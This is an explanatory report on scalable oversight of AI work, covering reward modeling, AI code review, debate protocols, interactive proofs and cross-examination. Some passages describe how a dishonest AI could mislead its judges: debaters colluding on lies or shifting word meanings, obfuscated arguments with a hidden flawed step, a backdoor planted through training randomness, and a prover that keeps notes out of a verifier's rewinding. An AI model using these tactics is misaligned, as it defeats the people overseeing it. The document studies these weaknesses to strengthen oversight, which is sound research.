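# Oversight of AI actions that humans can evaluate with AI help but cannot understand

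## Understanding an action, evaluating it with help, and being able to do neither

People oversee an AI system by judging what it does and acting on that judgment. They may reward the behaviour in training, allow it, block it, or investigate it afterwards. This used to be fairly easy because the person judging could do the task, or at least follow someone else doing it. AI systems now write programs, proofs and research plans that their reviewers could not have produced and sometimes cannot follow. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work *scalable oversight*, and most of their proposals use AI systems to help the human judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) holds that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

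A person can therefore judge an action correctly without understanding it, so this report distinguishes three kinds of action. An action is *understood* if a competent person can follow its reasons and check them without AI help. It is *evaluable-only* if a person can judge it reliably through an AI-assisted procedure but does not grasp why it is good. It is *unevaluable* if no available procedure lets a person judge it reliably. An "action" here is anything a system does or produces, such as an answer it gives or a command it runs on a server.

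Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give "reliably" a precise sense for claims that are either true or false. They certify a review only if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest system with probability at least 1 − γ, where δ and γ are error levels fixed in advance. Here δ limits *false acceptance*, in which something bad passes as good. A signature on a form does not limit either error. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, complains that much "human-in-the-loop" design asks a person only to approve or reject, which someone can do all day without understanding anything about the output. Such an approval does not make an action evaluable-only, because that requires some reason to think the verdict depends on the facts.

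### One software change in three versions

Suppose an AI system submits several thousand lines of code changes as a pull request, which lets people review the changes before they become part of the main code.

In the first version, a reviewer who knows the code base reads it through. She sees why each function changed, runs the tests, and could explain the whole thing to a colleague without looking at her computer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing roughly this ability to explain, in an interview resembling a thesis defence. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain its design and how it could fail, without AI-generated answers. Team members may each understand different parts, and nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole industry lacks that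 knowledge.

The second version comes from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Nobody reads the whole change. The first AI system wrote the code, and a second acts as critic and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic picks one step, a call to a library (ready-made code the program uses), and disputes what the library does. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that production runs a different version from the one documented. The human judge can then settle the dispute in a minute by looking up a version number.

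If the critic's objection is right, the judge has a reason to reject the change, and she understands that reason. If it is wrong, she knows only that one objection failed. To conclude that the change is good, she must also assume that a critic trying hard to win would have raised a better objection if one existed. She never learns why the other several thousand lines work. So she can understand why a change should be rejected, but when she accepts one, she has at best evaluated it without understanding it, and only if the assumption about the critic holds.

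The system might also choose to store the company's data in an unusual format because it predicts that this will make the software easier to extend over the next ten years. Every test passes with either format. The critic can argue for the usual one, but the judge cannot look up anything that would settle the argument, because the relevant facts lie in the future. The system's preference may also rest on patterns across a vast amount of code that it cannot put into words. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for severe AI risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recognise that some good reasons have no short description in natural language, and that oversight should somehow take account of them anyway. The reviewer can still approve or reject the format, but she has no reliable way to decide which to do, so the choice is unevaluable. She may still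 be able to evaluate the rest of the pull request, so the three terms apply to parts of an action as well as to the whole.

### What people do with the verdict

In training, the verdict becomes a reward. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores new outputs from the main model, and training shifts the main model towards outputs that score well. This takes surprisingly little human labour. According to Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. The method also passes on the raters' errors. For example, reward models tend to favour long answers, and Shah and colleagues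 suspect that tired raters who cannot judge the content may judge by length instead.

A verdict can also determine whether an action goes ahead. Coding agents normally work inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask permission to reach beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode OpenAI introduced in April 2026, in which a separate AI agent grants or refuses that permission in place of the user. People can also audit an action afterwards, when the code is already running, and may take weeks over a single case.

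These uses call for different evaluators. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that a checker in training can afford to be over-sensitive, since false alarms cost little there. Engineers who get too many false alarms stop using the tool. For the reviewer that OpenAI gives its engineers, the company therefore looks for findings that maximise

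P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of human checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm),

and knowingly lets some real flaws through to keep the rest credible. A clean report from that reviewer is accordingly weaker evidence than a clean report from a checker tuned to flag everything, and the 2025 post itself warns teams against treating it as a guarantee.

### The target: as good as if the human understood

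Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight *amplified oversight*, and its 2025 plan for it starts from a principle that Shah and colleagues call *informed oversight*. Under this principle, overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced its outputs and always endorsed those outputs correctly. Misalignment here means that a system knowingly causes harm its developers did not intend. What the system "knew" includes even habits that training has built into it and that it could not report, much as a person has biases they are unaware of.

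Amplified oversight has a narrower goal, which applies to one input and one output at a time. The human should give feedback as good as they could give if they "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

Both conditions describe an imaginary judge. The real judge's feedback has to be as good as the imaginary judge's, so good evaluation is defined in terms of understanding, even though the real judge need not understand the action. In the pull request, a reviewer who has checked one version number should reach the same verdict as a reviewer who understands every reason behind every line.

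This creates two problems. Nobody can consult the imaginary judge, so on the hardest cases nobody can directly compare the two verdicts. The target also covers only what the system knows. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties. A judge who knew all the system's reasons would approve the compound, and the harm would still follow. Even perfect amplified oversight would not prevent this kind of harm, which they count as a mistake to be handled by other means.

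Any hope of reaching the target depends on using AI systems to bring out the reasons. In *debate*, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In *recursive reward modeling*, developers train assistants on human feedback and use them to help people give feedback on harder tasks. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but if a second system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether those lines go against what the client wanted.

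### Why judging may be easier than making

All of this relies on the idea that evaluating work takes less effort or skill than producing it. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of sudoku, which is slow to solve but easy to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but very little time to try out. Computer science has a formal counterpart to this idea. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P.

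Leike, writing about OpenAI's approach, adds the example of peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet committees judging the same papers agreed on 77 percent of accept-or-reject decisions. That figure somewhat overstates the reviewers' reliability, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

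Leike also gives examples where evaluation is harder than generation. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is much easier than recognising that some string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. The exceptions that matter for oversight involve somebody hiding something. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer unfamiliar with the technique would approve the training code. If the reviewer thinks suspicious code is too dangerous to run before approving it, rewriting it from scratch might be less work than finding the hidden flaw.

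John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the famous intuition amounts to saying that checking is easier than solving wherever checking is easy. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. One commenter replied that a person who delegates work can send back any program that does not obviously halt. Wentworth answered that this helps little against an adversary, who will look for cases that seem obvious but are not.

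Finding a security flaw in a large program is hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. A commenter in that discussion had looked at entries from a contest in writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Showing that a program has no flaws is much harder than either, because the claim covers every possible input. With an AI critic, a person can confirm reported flaws instead of searching for them, but still cannot confirm that the program has none, which is the same gap the reviewer faced after looking up the library version.

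OpenAI runs an AI code reviewer on every internal pull request. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by the company's Codex system, and 46 percent of these comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer caught a large share of known serious flaws using a small fraction of the computation that had gone into generating the code. But Trębacz and colleagues also found that when they reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also included only flaws that people had already identified, so it left out those that people would miss. The advantage of reviewing over generating seems to depend on the task and conditions. Anyone relying on it for a new kind of work is assuming that it holds there too, which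 is a bigger assumption if the AI that produced the work may be trying to deceive.

### Too slow to understand, or beyond understanding

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. This brings to mind a system that notices things no human can. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that such cases belong to the problem. But in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he argues that the central case is AI taking more actions than people have time to investigate, even though they would eventually understand any one of them. If one pull request takes a reviewer a week to understand and AI systems submit 200 a week, the company needs 200 full-time reviewers.

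On this view, the budget of human labour per action matters most because it determines how subtle a flaw overseers can catch. Shlegeris distinguishes two ways of running short. Good verdicts may cost too much money, or they may arrive too late and leave agents idle. He cares about the budget because he expects much of the danger to come from early systems not far above human ability. He finds it implausible that people would miss a dangerous action by such a system if they spent an AI project's entire budget on examining it, but very plausible that they would miss it on a realistic budget. He grants that this difference stops mattering for arbitrarily subtle actions.

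Figures from 2026 fit his account. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. They also studied open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent. Over roughly the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent on the others. The more natural reading is that reviewers are giving each line less attention, though cleaner code could explain part of the drop, and open-source habits may differ from those inside the labs.

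If an action can be understood but only slowly, people can occasionally take the time to understand it fully. Shlegeris expects researchers to manage a few such judgments themselves, with difficulty. They can compare these with the quick, AI-assisted verdicts and count how often the quick verdicts were wrong. Overseers can't make this comparison for actions that nobody can understand. Even where they can, a handful of slow checks can miss rare errors. The calculation Bodkin and colleagues make for their own audits also applies here. If a quarter of cases are bad, 17 random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, but if one case in twenty is bad, the same chance requires 90 checks.

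A better procedure can also move these boundaries by letting a person judge a claim they could not judge before. Suppose a system claims that a table of numbers C is the product of two other tables, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Computing the product the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. A method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds lets a checker become confident in C without computing the product, using about 3n² multiplications per try. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br), and compares it with Cr. If C is wrong, each try exposes the error with probability at least ½, so a wrong C passes five independent tries with probability at most 1/32.

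Zhang and colleagues use this example in a model of a human reviewer whose accuracy depends on effort, expertise and the mental load of each check, and whose fatigue limits the number of checks. Five random checks meet both of their error targets, but multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort does not. They assumed the mental loads rather than measuring them, so the example shows that splitting up a review can help a tired or inexpert person, but not how often it does. In their model, each additional check also gives the reviewer another chance to mistakenly reject something true.

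Whether someone can evaluate an action depends as much on the person as on the procedure. Lumbroso describes having AI systems build an entire mobile app for him in a programming language he didn't need to read. He could test whether each feature worked, so the reasons that concerned the app's purpose were *verifiable* to him. The reasons for the implementation were only *legible*, in that he could read them, and *contestable*, in that they came with a statement of what would overturn them. Someone else would have had to check them. This is one practitioner's account of his own project, but the same app was plainly easier for one person to evaluate than for another.

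An action can also move from one of these categories to another over time. Doctors prescribe treatments that clinical trials have shown to work even when the mechanism is still unknown. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes handling AI findings the same way, by using them once they are verified, labeling them as not yet understood, and continuing to work on the explanation. Since not all of them will be explained, the paper suggests starting with the findings whose failure would do the most harm.

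## Theory of how a weak judge can check a stronger system

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling and researchers at OpenAI proposed debate. Both methods are meant to help a person reliably judge work they could not judge alone. Both use ideas from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve computational problems. Most of the later mathematical work is on debate.

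### Training the judge's assistants first

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, begin with ordinary training on a reward model. This works only if the person giving feedback can tell good results from bad ones. She may be unable to if the result is a file of machine code, or a new gene in an ecosystem whose effects appear much later. Their remedy is to repeat the method on harder and harder tasks:

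1. The user trains a first agent on a task whose results she can judge herself.
2. She moves to a harder task and a second agent. The first agent helps her evaluate what the second produces, for example by summarising it or by solving a part of the problem that she has split off.
3. Her assisted feedback trains a new reward model, which trains the second agent.
4. The second agent helps her evaluate a third, on a harder task again.

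One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read a whole book for every attempt. So developers first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can also tell whether an assistant has done one well. The user then scores each novel using the assistants' reports, and a reward model learns from her scores.

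The method assumes that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough, and that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" may be as hard as working out the answer. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to write. Each assistant's task must also be simpler and narrower than the one it helps to judge. Otherwise, the chain of assistants helping to judge other assistants would never reach a task the user can judge alone.

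The assistants must also cover every aspect of the result between them. If none of them checks whether the plot comes from an existing book, a stolen plot scores as well as an original one, and if stolen plots tend to be better constructed, training will favour them. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for aspects the proposal leaves out.

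Errors can pass up the chain in much the same way. If the assistant that summarises plots has learned to produce tidy summaries, it may leave out contradictions in the story. The user then doesn't see them, and the novelist agent isn't penalised for writing them. If that agent later helps her judge a longer series of books, it will probably overlook contradictions there too. By then she is doing a smaller share of the evaluation herself and is less likely to notice.

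Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow or die out. If developers could keep them within bounds, the argument for trusting the last agent would resemble a proof by induction, in which the user checks the first agent directly and each sound agent makes the next one sound. But the argument works only if every step holds. If each of ten steps had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, all ten would hold only about 60 percent of the time. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because training pushes each new agent towards whatever its evaluators fail to penalise.

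Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a version of *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed. In iterated amplification, a person who cannot answer a question splits it into smaller ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with bigger questions in the next round. Recursive reward modeling has the same structure but trains the model by reward instead of imitation.

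### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.

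The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded. Developers can train one network to play both sides, which keeps the debaters equally strong. After training, they can take the system's answer without running the debate.

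The proposal depends on a single claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, since it may be true for only some questions and judges. If it is true, a debater facing a strong opponent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which the judge asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first debater points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has now changed her mind twice, and may have felt sure each time. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. If the first debater had replied to Bali by switching to Hawaii, it would have lost,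 because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

A debater also needs to expose only one flaw to win, however many good points its opponent has made. In human debating competitions, speakers lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered, and Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find the rule for AI debates unnatural. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still side with the moving one.

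### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose one system, the proponent, claims that a software change is safe, and another, the critic, disputes it. The critic has two possible objections, and the proponent has two possible replies to each:

- **Critic:** the new code crashes on empty files.
  - **Proponent:** the program never receives empty files. (The judge would find this true.)
  - **Proponent:** the code handles empty files correctly. (She would find this false.)
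- **Critic:** the new code deletes old backups.
  - **Proponent:** another server keeps copies. (False.)
  - **Proponent:** the company no longer needs them. (False.)

The change is unsafe because the proponent has no good reply to the objection about backups. The judge can reach this verdict without looking at the whole tree, because a good critic compares the two objections in advance and raises the one about backups. The proponent gives one of its replies, the judge finds it false, and she rejects the change after reading two statements.

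If the critic had raised the empty files instead, the proponent would have won and the judge would have accepted an unsafe change. The judge can therefore draw conclusions about the rest of the tree from what she reads only if both debaters have picked their best moves. When they do, she reads only a small part of the tree. A debate of ten statements with three options at each turn could go 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, but she reads only ten statements. She may not need all ten. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and argues that complex tasks can require very little human judgment.

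Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good, since that depends on every way the game could continue. But she can count the score at the end, and one game between two strong players is decent evidence about the opening.

### From checking an answer to judging a debate

The complexity classes P and NP make this comparison precise by defining "quickly" as in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Leike and colleagues give an example from NP, deciding whether a map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Finding such a route can take exponential time with known methods, but a proposed route is evidence that anyone can check by following it.

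PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible piece of evidence in turn and reuse the same memory for each. Most computer scientists believe it includes much more.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program H, which reads a question q and whatever statements the debaters make, and returns yes or no. They then ask which questions this judge can settle if the AI systems have unlimited computing power:

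| What H sees | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) accepts | P |
| One proposed solution | there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| A proposal and an objection | there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Above NP, inside PSPACE |
| A long debate | there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H accepts | PSPACE |

"There is" describes the turns of the debater arguing for "yes", because one good move is enough. "For every" describes the opponent's turns, because the first debater must have a reply to any move the opponent makes. An ordinary rater who scores a finished answer is in the second row, so she can recognise a good solution she couldn't have found, if she can check it directly. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every".

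A standard theorem in computer science shows that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as such an alternating chain, of manageable length and ending in a fast check. So for every PSPACE problem there is a fast judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. Debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who would win by exploring the tree of possible debates one path at a time, storing only the current path.

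Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose the proponent claims seven. It must split the range in two and give a count for each half, so it claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The second count is wrong, and the critic challenges it. The proponent splits again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The critic challenges the count for 13 to 16, then the count for 15 to 16, and the proponent has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge rules against the proponent because 15 is divisible by 3.

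Each split halves the range, so four splits narrow 16 numbers to one, and 100 splits do the same for more than 10³⁰. If the proponent had correctly said six, the critic could have challenged any range and still lost. The judge would then accept six after a few additions and a test of one number. She would be right, but her verdict would be evaluable-only in the strictest sense, because she would not have seen most of the primes she had accepted.

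The critic has to know which range contains the error, and for very large numbers that takes an enormous amount of computation. Irving and colleagues therefore call their theorem an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras criticise the original framework because an honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They propose protocols that keep the honest debater's workload realistic.

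The same analogy covers the other two designs. In recursive reward modeling, one agent proposes x and its assistant responds with y, so each extra level adds another alternation. Amplification corresponds to breaking a question down through many levels, which also reaches PSPACE. Debate has an advantage when there are too many subquestions to list. If the judge can compare two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best one in two statements, because the critic only has to name a better place. Amplification would have to compare the destinations in pairs over several levels.

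### Interactive proofs with one untrusted prover

Debate is related to the *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. In a well-known example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and the prover says they have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of being right ten times in a row is 1/1,024. Ten correct answers are therefore strong evidence that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

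An interactive proof must have the two properties that Zhang and colleagues require of a reliable review. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and *soundness* means that any prover has at most a small probability of convincing it of a false one. The test with the balls has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1/1,024. Soundness holds even against a prover that lies as well as possible, so it is more useful for oversight than an average error rate measured on cooperative systems.

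Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem, a result written as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. One prover can therefore handle the same class of problems as two debaters. Interactive proofs seem strictly better than debate in theory, because the verifier doesn't have to rely on anyone being honest.

### Why human judgment breaks the classical proofs

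Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic. It writes true as 1 and false as 0, replaces "x and y" with the product xy, and replaces "not x" with 1 − x. The whole problem becomes a polynomial, which can be evaluated at other numbers, such as x = 17, as well as at 0 and 1. The verifier asks the prover about the polynomial and tests the replies at random points. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most 20, agree at no more than 20 points. So if the verifier picks its test point at random from a million values, a false claim passes the test with probability at most 1 in 50,000.

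The verifier can only do this if it has the full formula for the computation. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is acceptable when some yes-or-no detail of it is true and when it is false, but not what she would think if the detail had the value 17. Nobody has the formula for her judgment, so the protocol can only use her answers to ordinary questions.

Theorists call such a source of answers an *oracle*. In the model Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use, the AI systems and the verifier can all consult it. An AI system does this by predicting from its training what a person would say, while the verifier pays a person to answer. A result *relativizes* if it still holds whatever oracle the parties can consult. The debate theorem relativizes, unlike IP = PSPACE, because the argument about "there is" and "for every" doesn't depend on how the judge works. The program H can ask a person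 a question at the last step without changing anything before it.

Debate handles the black box by adding a second system. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requires two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. They looked for a method that needs only one prover. Earlier work had already shown that no such method works for every computation that consults an oracle. For example, if the result depends on a million human answers and any one of them could change it, the verifier has to check all million.

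Chen and colleagues therefore mainly study *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The prover commits to the answers that it says people would give. With those answers fixed, the rest of the computation contains no black box, so the verifier can check it with the classical methods. The verifier then asks real people a random sample of the questions. If the final result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the prover's answers must be wrong, so k random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. As with the audits of Bodkin and colleagues, 90 checks bring this probability below 1% if ε is one in twenty.

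Chen and colleagues find robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn isn't very useful. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But their leading example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, doesn't fit this assumption well. If 11 people are asked about each of a contract's 1,000 passages, six wrong answers about the same passage, out of 11,000 in total, can hide a ruinous clause. The verifier would have to check thousands of answers to be confident of catching one of the six, which would take longer than reading the contract. A good critic would point to the clause. Debate is therefore better suited than spot checks to cases where one flaw ruins everything, as long as the critic finds the flaw and reports it. Spot checks suit questions where many pieces of evidence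 contribute to the answer and no single piece matters much.

### Cross-examination and the debater who changes its meaning

A dishonest debater can also win by being vague. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in 2019 in which people played the debaters and argued about physics puzzles. The dishonest player often avoided refutation by using a word in two senses.

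The prime-counting game allows a small version of this trick. There are four primes up to 10, but the proponent claims five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The proponent lists 2, 3 and 5 if the critic challenges the first range, and 5 and 7 if the critic challenges the second. Each list looks fine on its own, but the debate follows only one of them, so the judge may never see that 5 was counted twice.

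Here the critic could say that "between" is ambiguous. Pointing out the ambiguity was much harder in one of the physics debates. The dishonest player argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The player used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent questioned whether displacement increased, and the ice plus the air when the opponent questioned whether water would spill. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so the honest player had little room to explain this to a judge already confused about displacement.

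Barnes and colleagues responded with *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, and the copy doesn't know what has happened since. The critic can ask such a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the critic attacks the second range, which contains only the prime 7. If it says yes, the critic attacks the addition, because the proponent has counted 5 twice. If copies disagree, the critic shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes.

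AI systems are well suited to this procedure because developers can copy a model and restore it to an earlier state. Barnes and colleagues had to imitate this with people, for instance by giving each player a partner who left the room and could later answer questions without knowing how the debate had gone.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which contains questions whose supporting evidence may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read or the debaters to state in full. Questioning copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other makes the debater behave as though it had written all the evidence down beforehand. The critic can then direct the judge to the few lines that contradict each other.

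Barnes and colleagues thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still get past the critic by answering every question with the claim that it is badly framed. They hoped the critic could quote such a reply whenever the debater later relied on the point it had refused to settle. Their argument also assumes the critic can predict how its opponent's copies will answer, which is reasonable if both debaters are copies of one model but less so otherwise.

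The same idea also works with a single prover. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues have the verifier save the prover's state and restore it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. For robust computations, this removes the need for a truthful opponent and for cryptography. In their largest test, the verifier consulted the oracle roughly 76 times, compared with about 67 million times for a direct evaluation. The oracle was a small image classifier, so the test measured the saving in queries and involved no human judgment. They warn that the guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. An AI agent with its own files could easily do that.

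### What the judge learns and what training finds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally define what a debate protocol should guarantee. If a claim is true, the honest proponent must win against every possible opponent with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. If the claim is false, the honest critic must keep every possible proponent's chance of winning below one half by a similar margin. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can then make the probability of error as small as desired. The guarantee covers even lies that nobody has thought of yet, but it assumes that an honest debater takes part and that the human answers define what counts as correct.

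Real judges repeat their mistakes, and other judges make the same ones. A dishonest debater could steer the argument towards a question that most people get wrong, and adding more judges wouldn't help. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this problem as unsolved and describes every debate protocol so far as insufficient in some respect.

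The theorems also don't guarantee that the judge understands what is being debated. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The critic says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, a minor result used to prove the main one. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference, which is roughly this: the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, so there is only one free functor. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. If the critic accepts the premises and denies the conclusion, it loses. It can't move on to another lemma, because it said the first mistake was in this one.

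The judge has then ruled correctly on a proof she can't explain. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this uncomfortable, and they were unsure whether people can reliably check logic full of words they don't know. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hoped that debate would leave people fully understanding why an answer is correct, with the model serving only as a tool for reaching that understanding. Some debates may well achieve this. But the PSPACE theorem would hold even if the judge learned only who won, and it is powerful because she doesn't have to follow most of the argument.

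The theorems describe optimal play, but developers have to find good play through training. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play would converge to optimal play. They describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then gradually forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. It is also unclear whether a nearly optimal debater is nearly honest, since its remaining mistakes could be points it missed or lies that usually work.

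A trained critic will also have limits that the theorem's critic doesn't. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, the judge assumes an argument is correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. They had already noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit this rule by making an argument so large that the opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it.

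## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The OpenAI researchers changed the rules of their physics debates several times, but dishonest players could still use arguments that both sides knew were wrong, because neither side could find the wrong step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) named this the *obfuscated argument* problem. The judge sees a critic who insists there is a mistake but can't point to it.

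### How to build an argument that nobody can refute

By then, each player supported an answer with a few sub-claims, the debate moved on to one of these, and whoever won the last round won the debate. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably not answer the physics questions themselves. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a player could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so this conclusion rests mostly on the players' own experience.

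A player who has to defend a false answer first picks a related sub-claim that has about a 50 percent chance of being true, would support the answer if true, and sounds like something an honest player would say. The player asserts both the sub-claim and the step from it to the answer, then defends each in the same way.

Formal logic gives a cleaner version. Suppose a debater wants to prove a false statement F. It picks some statement A that nobody can easily check and makes two claims:

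1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these prove F, so they can't both be true. If A is true, claim 2 is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false, while claim 2 counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can then split both claims again, using new statements that nobody can check. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and after twenty there are more than a million, but still only one is false. A critic who picks a claim at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

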